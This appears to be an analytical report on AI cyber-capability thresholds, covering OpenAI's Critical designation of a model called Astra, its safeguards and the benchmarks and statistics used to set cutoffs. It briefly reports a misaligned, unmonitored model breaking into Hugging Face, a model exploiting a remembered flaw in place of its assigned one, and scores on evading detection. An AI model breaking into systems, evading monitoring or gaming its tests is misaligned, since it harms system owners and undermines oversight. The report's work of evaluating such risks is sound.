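This is strong evidence that Astra can build serious zero-day exploits. It is weaker evidence that Astra meets the exact wording of the first Critical condition, which requires such exploits in "many" critical systems and at all levels of severity. OpenAI's summary matches that wording, stating that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems". But OpenAI described in detail only one browser and one operating system, along with the V8 results. Either it had more evidence than it published, or it applied its definition cautiously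 and called Astra Critical somewhat before the evidence fully met it.

OpenAI then restricted what most users could do with the model. It first allowed a small group of testers to use it for advanced cyber work, and planned to extend this to defenders through an access program called Daybreak Blue. It also trained Astra to refuse more often. In tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has further filters meant to catch requests the model doesn't refuse, and it sets tighter limits on accounts it considers risky.

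OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also interrupt ordinary customers' legitimate work, some of it unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that a ChatGPT user might have to review a flagged action before continuing, while for software connected directly to the model, the task would stop.

### Why companies act on "cannot rule out"

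A model may fail a test only because the testing was weak, so OpenAI's policy treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what the model can do. One good demonstration can prove that a model has crossed a threshold, but to prove that it hasn't, the company needs reasons to believe that nobody else could get it to perform better.

A company sometimes cannot prove either that a model has reached a cyber threshold or that it remains below it. A fast-improving model may be in this position for its entire time on the market. GPT-5.3-Codex was in this position in February, and Astra was for most of August.

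The case for adding safeguards before a company is sure that a model is dangerous rests mostly on comparing the harms of adding them and leaving them out. Suppose that safeguards do 1 unit of harm to the company, through delay and annoyed customers, while releasing a dangerous model without them does 50 units of harm to the world. If the safeguards would prevent all of that harm, they are worth adding whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 50. A company that waited until it was 90% sure would act far too late. The real numbers are unknown, but the harms OpenAI has in mind run to hundreds of billions of dollars, so the probability that justifies precaution is probably small.

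Safeguards also take time to build, so OpenAI's policy is to start work on them when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before formally deciding that it has. OpenAI had used the same approach for biology in June 2025, when it expanded its safeguards as its models neared the High threshold in that area.

However, precaution makes the labels less informative. A model "treated as High" could be well above the line or a little below it, and outsiders can't tell which. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of the 2025 revision, makes the related complaint that OpenAI made it harder to think about how dangerous different models are when it abolished its Low and Medium levels. OpenAI answered that those levels had played no part in how it carried out the policy.

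Precaution also disrupts a company's work much less at High than at Critical. When OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High, it added the High safeguards and sold the model. The equivalent step for Astra on 7 August would have been to halt development until a Critical standard existed. OpenAI instead paused only the work that fell short of its new security rules. The policy arguably allows this, since it calls for additional safeguards when a model is forecast to reach Critical. By the time OpenAI made the formal finding, it could announce in the same post that the safeguards were good enough for release.

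Outsiders can't easily judge whether OpenAI ever met the condition for lifting a halt. On 1 September, the company explained what Critical safeguards must achieve, such as preventing malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in critical systems, and described the measures it had taken. But it has published nothing for Critical comparable to the policy's long appendix for High, which includes security controls and examples of how to test safeguards.

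### How firmly the thresholds bind a company

The 2025 policy does not define "hardened" or explain how a hardened target differs from a "reasonably hardened" one. Evaluators might disagree about whether a hospital is reasonably hardened if it installs updates promptly and requires two-step logins but has twenty-year-old scanners on the same network. Since High depends partly on whether a model can attack such targets, they could watch the same test and disagree about whether the model reaches High.

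OpenAI combines test scores with judgment. It sets "indicative thresholds" in advance on automated tests, and a model that reaches one may have crossed the capability threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, then considers all the evidence and can ask for more. OpenAI has good reason not to rely on scores alone, since Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench would have been a poor basis for a designation, given the worry about contamination. But the policy does not state the indicative thresholds for cyber, so outsiders cannot check them or the committee's judgment.

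The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the 2025 version more sensibly organised than the previous one, but found its thresholds "moderately" worrying, especially those for cyber. It also objected that OpenAI did not say how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concluded that the policy "isn't much of a commitment". Events have partly supported this criticism. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment only for "large-scale internal deployment" of a High model, and it was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. A threshold offers little protection when the developer misjudges whether a model has crossed it, and according to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what this model could do.

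OpenAI can also change the rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called the policy a "living document", and the company still does. The Safety Advisory Group recommends amendments, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides, as with releases. Leadership appoints the group's members and can act without consulting it. The main internal check is that a board committee can review decisions and the full board can reverse them.

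Under one clause, OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It may do so only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it publicly announces the change, and it stays more protective than the rival. The duty to announce the change is useful, but OpenAI could easily stay more protective than a rival with no safeguards. Most of the protection therefore comes from the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself. The company did not invoke the clause when it announced Astra's designation.

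AI companies have strong commercial reasons to interpret thresholds leniently, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI gave in to them. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he sued the company on 16 November, claiming that it knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public. He blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misaligned models, and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

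OpenAI's conduct since August is some evidence against the simplest version of that story. It delayed Astra, paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, and held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These decisions cost money, but they also followed a public embarrassment, when caution was good for the company's reputation. They are therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do in a year with less public scrutiny and a rival a month ahead.

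In November OpenAI brought in staff from four outside organisations as "embedded assessors". Critics said this fell well short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman had promised in September, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the arrangement.

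On commercial pressure, OpenAI replies that no developer should have to bear the burden of caution alone. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for standards that all the leading developers would share. The first common threshold they proposed would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor what its model is doing, not on the model's hacking skill.

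## How is a model's skill at cyberattacks tested?

OpenAI rated Astra Critical based on automatically graded exercises and on attacks lasting more than a day against real software. Other tests fall between these two in realism. The simple tests are easy to repeat on every new model, but the best models now solve nearly all of them. Realistic tests still separate strong models from weaker ones, though they take longer to run and their results are harder to interpret.

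In almost all of these tests, the model works as an agent. It gets a goal and a computer, then enters commands and reads the output until it succeeds, gives up or reaches a limit. Testers usually set this limit in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. They also tend to switch off the safeguards that ordinary users would face, to measure what the model can do without them.

### Capture-the-flag tasks

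In a capture-the-flag task, a model has to find a hidden string, or "flag". These tasks come from competitions between human security teams. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is a public benchmark of 40 professional-level tasks from four such competitions. For each task, the model gets a short description of the goal, some files and a computer with common security tools. In one task, the files are a copy of a website protected by one-time passwords. The copy contains a dummy flag, and the model has to get past the login on a separate test server to find the real one. A program checks the string that the model submits and awards 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.

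Zhang and colleagues also recorded how long the fastest human team took on each task, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. These times predicted quite well which tasks the 2024 models could solve. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the tasks in a single attempt, and without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

By April 2026, both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview scored 100%, according to *Section 3*, hugobowne's transcription of part of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks, for technical reasons. Other testers set up the test differently. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), for instance, used 39 tasks, allowed three submissions for each and averaged the results of three runs.

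The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a suite of 96 short tasks, in four levels based on the experience a person would need. Apprentice tasks suit someone with one to three years in cybersecurity, while expert tasks call for ten years or more. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a 73% success rate on expert tasks for Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports success rates of 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in AISI's next round.

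Running these tasks is cheap. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the cost of running pairs of models on tasks that both solved every time. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, cost 28 cents. Testers can therefore afford several attempts at each task, which they need because a model may fail at a task it completed the day before.

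A capture-the-flag task usually tests one skill in isolation. Its designer planted the flaw and made sure that a solution exists, which a real attacker can't count on. Competitors also publish their solutions, which may end up in a model's training data. And high scores have made many of these tests useless for comparing the best models. OpenAI retired its internal capture-the-flag tests for this reason in September 2026, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

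Some individual skills remain difficult for models. Irregular, a security company that tests models for their developers, ran 22 short exercises on Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives average success rates of 100% in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% in evasion (avoiding detection). GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, scored 51% in evasion. An overall average would hide how little Astra improved on that skill.

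### Known flaws in real software

*CyberGym* (2025) tests models on 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects, rather than planted ones. The model gets a description of a flaw and the program's code from before the repair, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. In a harder version, the model has to look for flaws itself. The programs' developers had already fixed every flaw in the set, so testers have a known answer to check against.

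Anthropic ran CyberGym on Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026 but had dropped it by July, when the system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Claude Opus 5 came out. It dropped the test because the best models score at or near the maximum. An extended version, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), has 920 flaws from 139 projects, and the model must find a flaw, trigger it and then repair it.

Triggering a flaw often only crashes the program, and an attacker usually wants control of it. CVE-Bench, named after the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, tests whether a model can exploit real flaws in web applications. Yuxuan Zhu, Antony Kellermann and colleagues published CVE-Bench in the proceedings of the 42nd International Conference on Machine Learning, according to *CWE-bench* (2026), a later benchmark with more emphasis on defence. OpenAI used CVE-Bench to judge whether models had reached its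 High threshold, then retired it in September along with the capture-the-flag tests.

*ExploitGym* (2026) is a larger test of exploitation, with 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux operating system and Chrome's V8 engine. Anthropic and OpenAI both use a version with 869 flaws. The model is given an input that triggers a flaw and must turn it into an exploit that reads a secret. The test creates a new secret for each run so that the model can't memorise it.

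A model can obtain the secret by exploiting a different flaw from the one in the task, so a second AI model checks how it got in. When Anthropic ran the test, however, the checker was the same model that was taking it. This weakens the check, although a model still can't pass without obtaining the secret.

ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in V8 and gives credit for partial progress. A model can earn up to 16 marks on each flaw, for steps ranging from reaching the faulty code to running commands of its choice. Anthropic counted 2 complete exploits by Claude Opus 4.8, 99 by Opus 5 and 132 by Mythos 5, with each model making the same number of attempts.

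Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI gave it five attempts at each flaw and awarded full marks if any one of them succeeded completely, so Astra may have failed many times. OpenAI also described a case that supports its worry about contamination. Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and broke in using a 2024 flaw it remembered instead. That could be useful to a real attacker if the target had not been updated, but it is poor evidence that Astra can work out an attack on an unfamiliar flaw.

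Most of the work in such benchmarks goes into building them. *CyberGym-E2E* explains that people found many of the older flaws on systems so old that today's AI agents can't run on them without extra work. Running the tests can also take a long time. Anthropic gave its models two hours per flaw in one set of ExploitGym runs and six in another. At two hours each, a single pass through 869 flaws could take up to 1,738 hours of machine time.

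These tests give the model much of what a real attacker would have to discover, especially that a flaw exists and roughly where it is. They also tend to use only part of a product. Anthropic's Firefox test, for example, leaves out the sandbox, a barrier meant to stop an attack in a web page from reaching the rest of the computer. Mythos 5 produced a full exploit in 221 of 250 attempts on this test and Opus 5 in 131, but these are not success rates against Firefox as people use it.

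Access to source code is another advantage that attackers often lack, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that success with it might not carry over to attacks without it. SRE-Bench tests part of this by having a model work out, without the source code, how 262 compiled programs function. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 99.2% of them within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test covers only analysis, not a whole attack, but these results weaken the warning as it applies to the newest models.

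### Flaws that nobody has found yet

The next step is to ask a model to find new flaws in up-to-date software. Anthropic does this with about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects, and gives the model no clue about where a flaw might be. The model scores 0.2 for a crash that involves the program's memory, more for greater control, and 1.0 for taking over what the program does next.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 scored above zero on nearly the same share of these targets (79.4% and 80%), but Mythos 5 reached the top score on 13 targets and Opus 5 on only 4. A threshold for exploiting flaws could therefore separate the two models, even though a threshold for finding flaws would group them together. Both conditions in OpenAI's Critical level concern attacks that work, so a test that only measures whether a model can find flaws could not show that the model had met them.

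Irregular's FrontierCyber tests models on off-the-shelf software and hardware, including phones and databases. Testers give the model a security goal they can verify, without planting a flaw or planning a route to the goal. Irregular reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the process, Astra found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system.

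| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels come from Irregular's predictions, and up to the Hard level they don't match the results well. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Setting a cut-off at "solves Hard challenges" would be risky without first checking that those challenges are harder for models. The Elite label did match the results, but that level has only seven challenges.

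OpenAI also had its own experts supervise Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system. It gave Astra the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. The experts watched for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then realised the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its exploit to the official release. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

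Irregular's conclusion is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, while OpenAI describes both of its targets as hardened and both attacks as successful. The two may mean different things by "hardened", or Astra may have needed the extra time and helpers that OpenAI allowed. OpenAI sensibly withheld the products' names until their makers could repair them, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to hardened systems, so the disagreement bears directly on whether Astra crossed it.

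Tests on real software need experts to confirm what the model has found and report it to the product's maintainers. Failures are also hard to interpret, because a model that finds nothing in a program may have missed a flaw, or there may have been none that anyone could find. Even a perfect attacker would therefore probably score below 100%, and nobody knows how far below. The tests also end once the model has compromised a single program or device, which is often only the first step in an attack on an organisation.

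### Cyber ranges and "The Last Ones"

A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to carry out a longer attack. The best-known results come from AISI's range "The Last Ones", which imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has up to 100 million tokens for each attempt. AISI counts how many steps the model completes and how many attempts reach the end.

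| Model | Result published | Full attacks completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | None | 16 of 32 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not stated |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 5, early version | July 2026 | 8 of 10 | Not stated |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, completing it in three of ten runs. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed runs must have averaged about 18. GPT-5.5 finished it too within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) first reported 2 complete runs out of 10, and by mid-May AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* had updated this to 3.

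The newer Mythos Preview is a later checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in training. It succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the older version, though both versions have the same name. Ten attempts are too few to be sure of a difference this size, but the newer version also finished a second range that the older one had not. This is a practical problem for a trigger that depends on testing before release, because a developer may keep training a model after handing over a copy.

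Opus 5 appears to have the latest result on "The Last Ones", in findings from AISI that Anthropic reproduced word for word. AISI judged the model about as capable on this range as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a model had one try at each, it would need about a 96% chance of success at each step to finish the range in three of ten attempts, and a little over 99% to finish it in eight. Real steps vary in difficulty and models can retry them, so these figures are rough.

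Running a range costs little. AISI estimated that a full attempt costs about $85 with Opus 4.6. The same run costs an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI had tested by July, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but neither did as well as Opus 4.6. Building a range takes much more effort, since experts have to design the network and a chain of weaknesses that leads through it. AISI had two ranges in May and had used a third by July.

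That third range, "Doing Life", resembles "The Last Ones" but adds basic defences such as antivirus software on every machine. No model had solved it by July. Opus 5 came closest, reaching step 22 of 23, though on average it completed fewer steps than Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. The other range, "Cooling Tower", imitates an industrial control system. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model, including Opus 5, has finished it. A model may fail there for reasons other than being bad at attacking industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview, for example, got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

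AISI's ranges don't test how an attacker chooses a victim or first gets in, and they have no active defenders. Irregular's CyScenarioBench covers some of this with simulated employees and monitoring that responds to the attack. Irregular draws the scenarios from real incidents and keeps them private so they don't leak into training data. It reports an average success rate of 59% for Astra over ten scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran nine scenarios and got 47% for Mythos 5 and 33.7% for Opus 5. The two sets of scenarios may not be equally hard, so Astra's higher score only suggests that it is better at cyberattacks than Mythos 5.

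### Trials with human participants

In the tests described so far, the model works alone. In an uplift trial, testers recruit participants of similar skill, randomly assign them to work with or without the model, and give everyone the same exercise. If 6 of 30 trainees complete the exercise without the model and 15 of 30 complete it with the model, the uplift for trainees is 30 percentage points.

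If each of those 60 people needs an eight-hour day, the trial takes 480 hours of their time to test one model. The developer may have released a successor before anyone has analysed the data. The result also applies only to the sort of people who took part. A model that turns trainees into competent attackers may not help an expert, and volunteers who take part for a day differ from a criminal group with months to work and a financial motive.

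Tests of a model alone give some evidence of how much it would help a human attacker. If a model completes a cyber range from a short written instruction, a novice who can set it up and type the instruction should get much the same result, unless a safeguard blocks it. These tests are less informative about experts. OpenAI notes that a human researcher still directs most AI-assisted work on security flaws, choosing where to look and keeping the model out of dead ends. OpenAI's test of Astra deliberately excluded this kind of direction, so a skilled attacker working with Astra might do better than Astra did alone.

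The right test therefore depends on how a threshold is worded. OpenAI's first condition for Critical requires a model to work without human help, so solo tests are the natural evidence. Google DeepMind's cyber level depends on how much a model helps attackers, which an uplift trial would measure more directly. None of the cyber capability tests that Anthropic listed for Opus 5 or that OpenAI listed for Astra compared people with and without the model.

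### The cyber time horizon

Scores from different tests are hard to compare, and a percentage loses its meaning when models solve everything. A time horizon puts results on a scale of human working time instead. Testers take a large set of tasks, find out how long each would take a human expert, and record how often the model succeeds. They then fit a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

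p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task and t is the time a human would need. The 50% horizon, h, is the task length, t, at which the model succeeds half the time. The slope, β, determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 0.4, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.67.

People often want to know what a model can do more than half the time. At a success rate of 80%, the odds are 4 to 1, so β(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by β, which is 0.4, gives 3.47, so the task must be 3.47 doublings shorter than h. Two to the power 3.47 is about 11, so the 80% horizon is roughly one eleventh of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of eleven hours would have an 80% horizon of about one hour.

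Any threshold stated as a time horizon would therefore have to specify the success rate. The 80% figure is more useful for judging whether a model could do a job reliably. An attacker who can easily try again may care more about the 50% figure, or an even lower one. Both figures are based on how long a person would need for the task, and the model may take far less time.

AISI uses its short tasks for this, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Human experts have timed themselves on more than a third of the tasks, and the times for the rest are estimates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the 80% horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, which is almost sixfold growth a year.

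Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI said in May that it was unclear whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. British ministers probably relied on these estimates when they claimed in April a doubling every four months, although AISI's published figure was 4.7 months.

Other researchers have found similar rates. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, applied METR's method for software work to five cyber benchmarks and found a doubling time of about 5 months. A later study by Lyptus Research, with ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results for software tasks.

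There is much less agreement about how long the horizon is at a given time. In June 2025 Peters put the 50% horizon of the best models at 6 minutes. Lyptus put it at roughly three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out eight months later. Together, these figures would mean a thirtyfold rise in eight months, whereas doubling every five months would give a threefold rise. Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of tasks and the effort allowed, since Peters gave each model a single attempt. The growth rate is therefore safer to quote than the horizon itself, which is a problem for thresholds because they have to be set at a fixed level.

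AISI's own estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model from before Mythos Preview is left out. But AISI is running out of tasks that are long enough. Its longest takes a human 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Without the token limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them. A government that set the cut-off at an 80% horizon of eight hours would be relying mainly on those six tasks, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt even with the limit.

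## How is a test result turned into a threshold and kept current?

A test score becomes a threshold once someone has decided how much harm a model with that score could do and how much of that harm is acceptable. Companies' published cyber thresholds leave most of this out. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes the AI startup Magic's policy for giving no probability of harm for its threshold, a model "effective at real-world cyberoffense operations".

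### From an acceptable harm to a score

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, explain how a regulator or company could derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold, which is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, the limit might forbid an AI model from raising the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. The regulator or company would then build a risk model, which traces how an attack leads to the damage, and use it to find the level of skill at which the risk would exceed the limit.

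Other industries have limits of this kind. In American aviation, a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Limits for disasters vary much more by industry and country. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable probabilities from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from another industry or country, and few set them by weighing costs against benefits.

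Suppose that in the small country whose AI office can examine four models a year, 100 criminal gangs each attack two large companies annually. To succeed, a gang must trick an employee, get working malware (malicious software) onto the company's machines, and reach the data or money. Gangs complete the malware step 25% of the time and all the other steps together 20% of the time. A successful attack costs $10 million. The expected loss is 100 × 2 × 0.25 × 0.20 × $10 million, or $100 million a year.

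The office should look for a step that gangs are bad at, because AI can help them most there. If gangs already succeeded at a step 95% of the time, even a perfect model could raise the loss by only about 5%. At the malware step, a perfect model could quadruple the loss. If the government will accept a loss of up to $200 million, the success rate for malware can rise to 50%, provided nothing else changes. The office then has to find out which test score corresponds to a 50% success rate.

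### What experts think a score means

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts nearly the same question. In their scenario, a gang sends targeted fake emails to employees of an S&P 500 company, installs malware, and steals from the company or demands a ransom. The researchers asked only about the malware step, which is easier to test because it depends on coding skill. Professional forecasters had estimated that the gang would have a 25% chance of succeeding at this step without AI.

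The test was Cybench, the benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. The experts looked at five of the tasks, with fastest human solve times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, they assumed it was the hardest one the gang's AI model could solve, and estimated the gang's chance of producing working malware with the model's help. They had 15 minutes per task to write down an estimate, discuss it in one of two groups, and revise it.

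Seven experts finished, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misread the question. According to the published result, early-2025 models raised the gang's chance from 25% to 30–35%, and a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%. The individual answers, averaged here by group, give rather different figures.

| Fastest human time for the hardest task the model can solve | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
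|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

For the hardest task, the five experts' final answers were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%, all outside the published range of 40–65%. In the invented country, Group A would set the cut-off at the four-hour task, where its average first passes 50%. Group B would never set one, because it puts the gang below 50% even at the hardest task. The average of all five experts first passes 50% at the hardest task.

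The groups had the same information about the tasks but disagreed about what it implied. Group A reasoned that many gangs have little technical skill, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that the tasks were tidy, isolated puzzles, that real malware work is messier, and that few people have the skill to use a model effectively. The discussions themselves may have caused some of the gap, since one member of Group B wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from the task's difficulty to its realism. Murray and colleagues concluded that building more capture-the-flag tasks would not resolve the disagreement, and that trials measuring how much a model helps people would be more useful.

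In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues published a larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. They estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage. Nine of the 43 experts they approached worked on one kind of attack, ransomware against small businesses. The model for it had ten uncertain quantities and five levels of AI skill, so each expert had to make 50 estimates and later revise them.

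The procedure comes from a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. After a discussion, the experts revise their answers separately. The researchers then combine the answers mathematically, so the experts don't have to reach a consensus.

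The experts disagreed much more about open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and this gap grew as the assumed AI became more skilled. This is a problem for the calculation in the invented country, which held the number of gangs, their attacks and the damage constant. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the level without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that level.

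The researchers had an AI model play five different experts to produce estimates for all nine scenarios. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's. The estimated increase in risk from the AI of the time was largest for amateur phishing, although neither of the study's two benchmarks tests the ability to deceive people. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right.

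The AI panels may be more useful for updating estimates than for making the first ones. A conventional expert study takes three to four months, and the models it covers may be out of date by then. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested AI panels on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a cyber benchmark and had the panel predict it from the other agents' scores. Across three benchmarks, panels built on two leading models were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. But on one of the benchmarks, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent whose score the panel was given. The same would be true of a new leading model, for which a threshold matters most.

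Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, but not to determine them until the estimates become more reliable. The evidence since 2024 supports that advice. If an office published a chain of estimates like the one above, critics could at least say which step they reject.

### Fixed scores, human standards and relative positions

An agency could state its cut-off as a fixed score, such as 30 exercises out of 50 or an 80% time horizon of eight hours. Developers can plan for a fixed score, and a given model will fall on the same side of it in any month, as long as testers run the test the same way. But the score becomes a weaker indicator of harm over time as companies improve their defences or test solutions leak into training data.

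A threshold that compares a model with people is easier to understand and doesn't depend on a particular test. Jackson and colleagues collected several such thresholds from company policies. A model meets Amazon's threshold if it would enable someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking to discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. Meta's framework includes finding flaws that expert teams would need a month or more to find. Magic asks whether a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.

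As with OpenAI's and Google's thresholds, the wording determines whether an agency should test the model alone or run an uplift trial. The agency would also have to decide which humans to measure. Cybench's times come from the fastest team in each competition, so an ordinary professional would take longer. A task can also take a long time because it is tedious rather than hard. In the 2025 pilot, one expert thought the two-hour task less demanding than the 42-minute one for this reason. AISI has only a few human timings for the six longest tasks in its suite.

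The other option is to set the threshold relative to the best current models. *Frontier AI Auditing* does this by counting a model as frontier for a year, and the US framework reportedly does it with the term "state-of-the-art". A relative rule suits an office that can examine only four models a year, because the number of models near the top stays fairly small. But the rule has no connection to harm, so in a year when twenty models were dangerous, it might cover only the top five. Models can also drop out of it quickly. Suppose the rule covers every model with at least half the best model's time horizon. If the best horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, today's leading model will fall outside the rule in less than five months.

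These kinds of cut-off work better together than alone. The agency could use a relative rule to choose which models to test and a fixed score to choose which to examine closely. A human standard would define what the score is meant to represent and help the agency choose a new score when the test changes.

### How many attempts a test needs

Suppose an agency sets its cut-off at a 50% success rate on "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a company network. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6 of 10. Both results could be luck, so they don't establish that the first version is below the cut-off and the newer one above it.

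The Wilson interval, a standard formula for small samples, gives the range of true success rates that fit a result:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 3 successes in 10, the middle of the interval is 35.6% and the margin on each side is 24.8 points, so the true rate could be from about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it could be from 31% to 83%. Both intervals include 50%, so ten attempts aren't enough to tell whether either version is above or below the cut-off. Even Claude Opus 5's 8 in 10 gives an interval from 49% to 94%, which also includes 50%.

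A model that succeeds 60% of the time would need about 100 attempts before the whole confidence interval was above 50%. At the $85 per attempt that AISI estimated for Claude Opus 4.6, this would cost $8,500, which is very little for a government deciding whether to delay a major product. But more attempts at one range only show more precisely how the model does on that simulated network. Testers need more ranges to learn whether it can attack other networks.

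### When a doubtful score should bring a review

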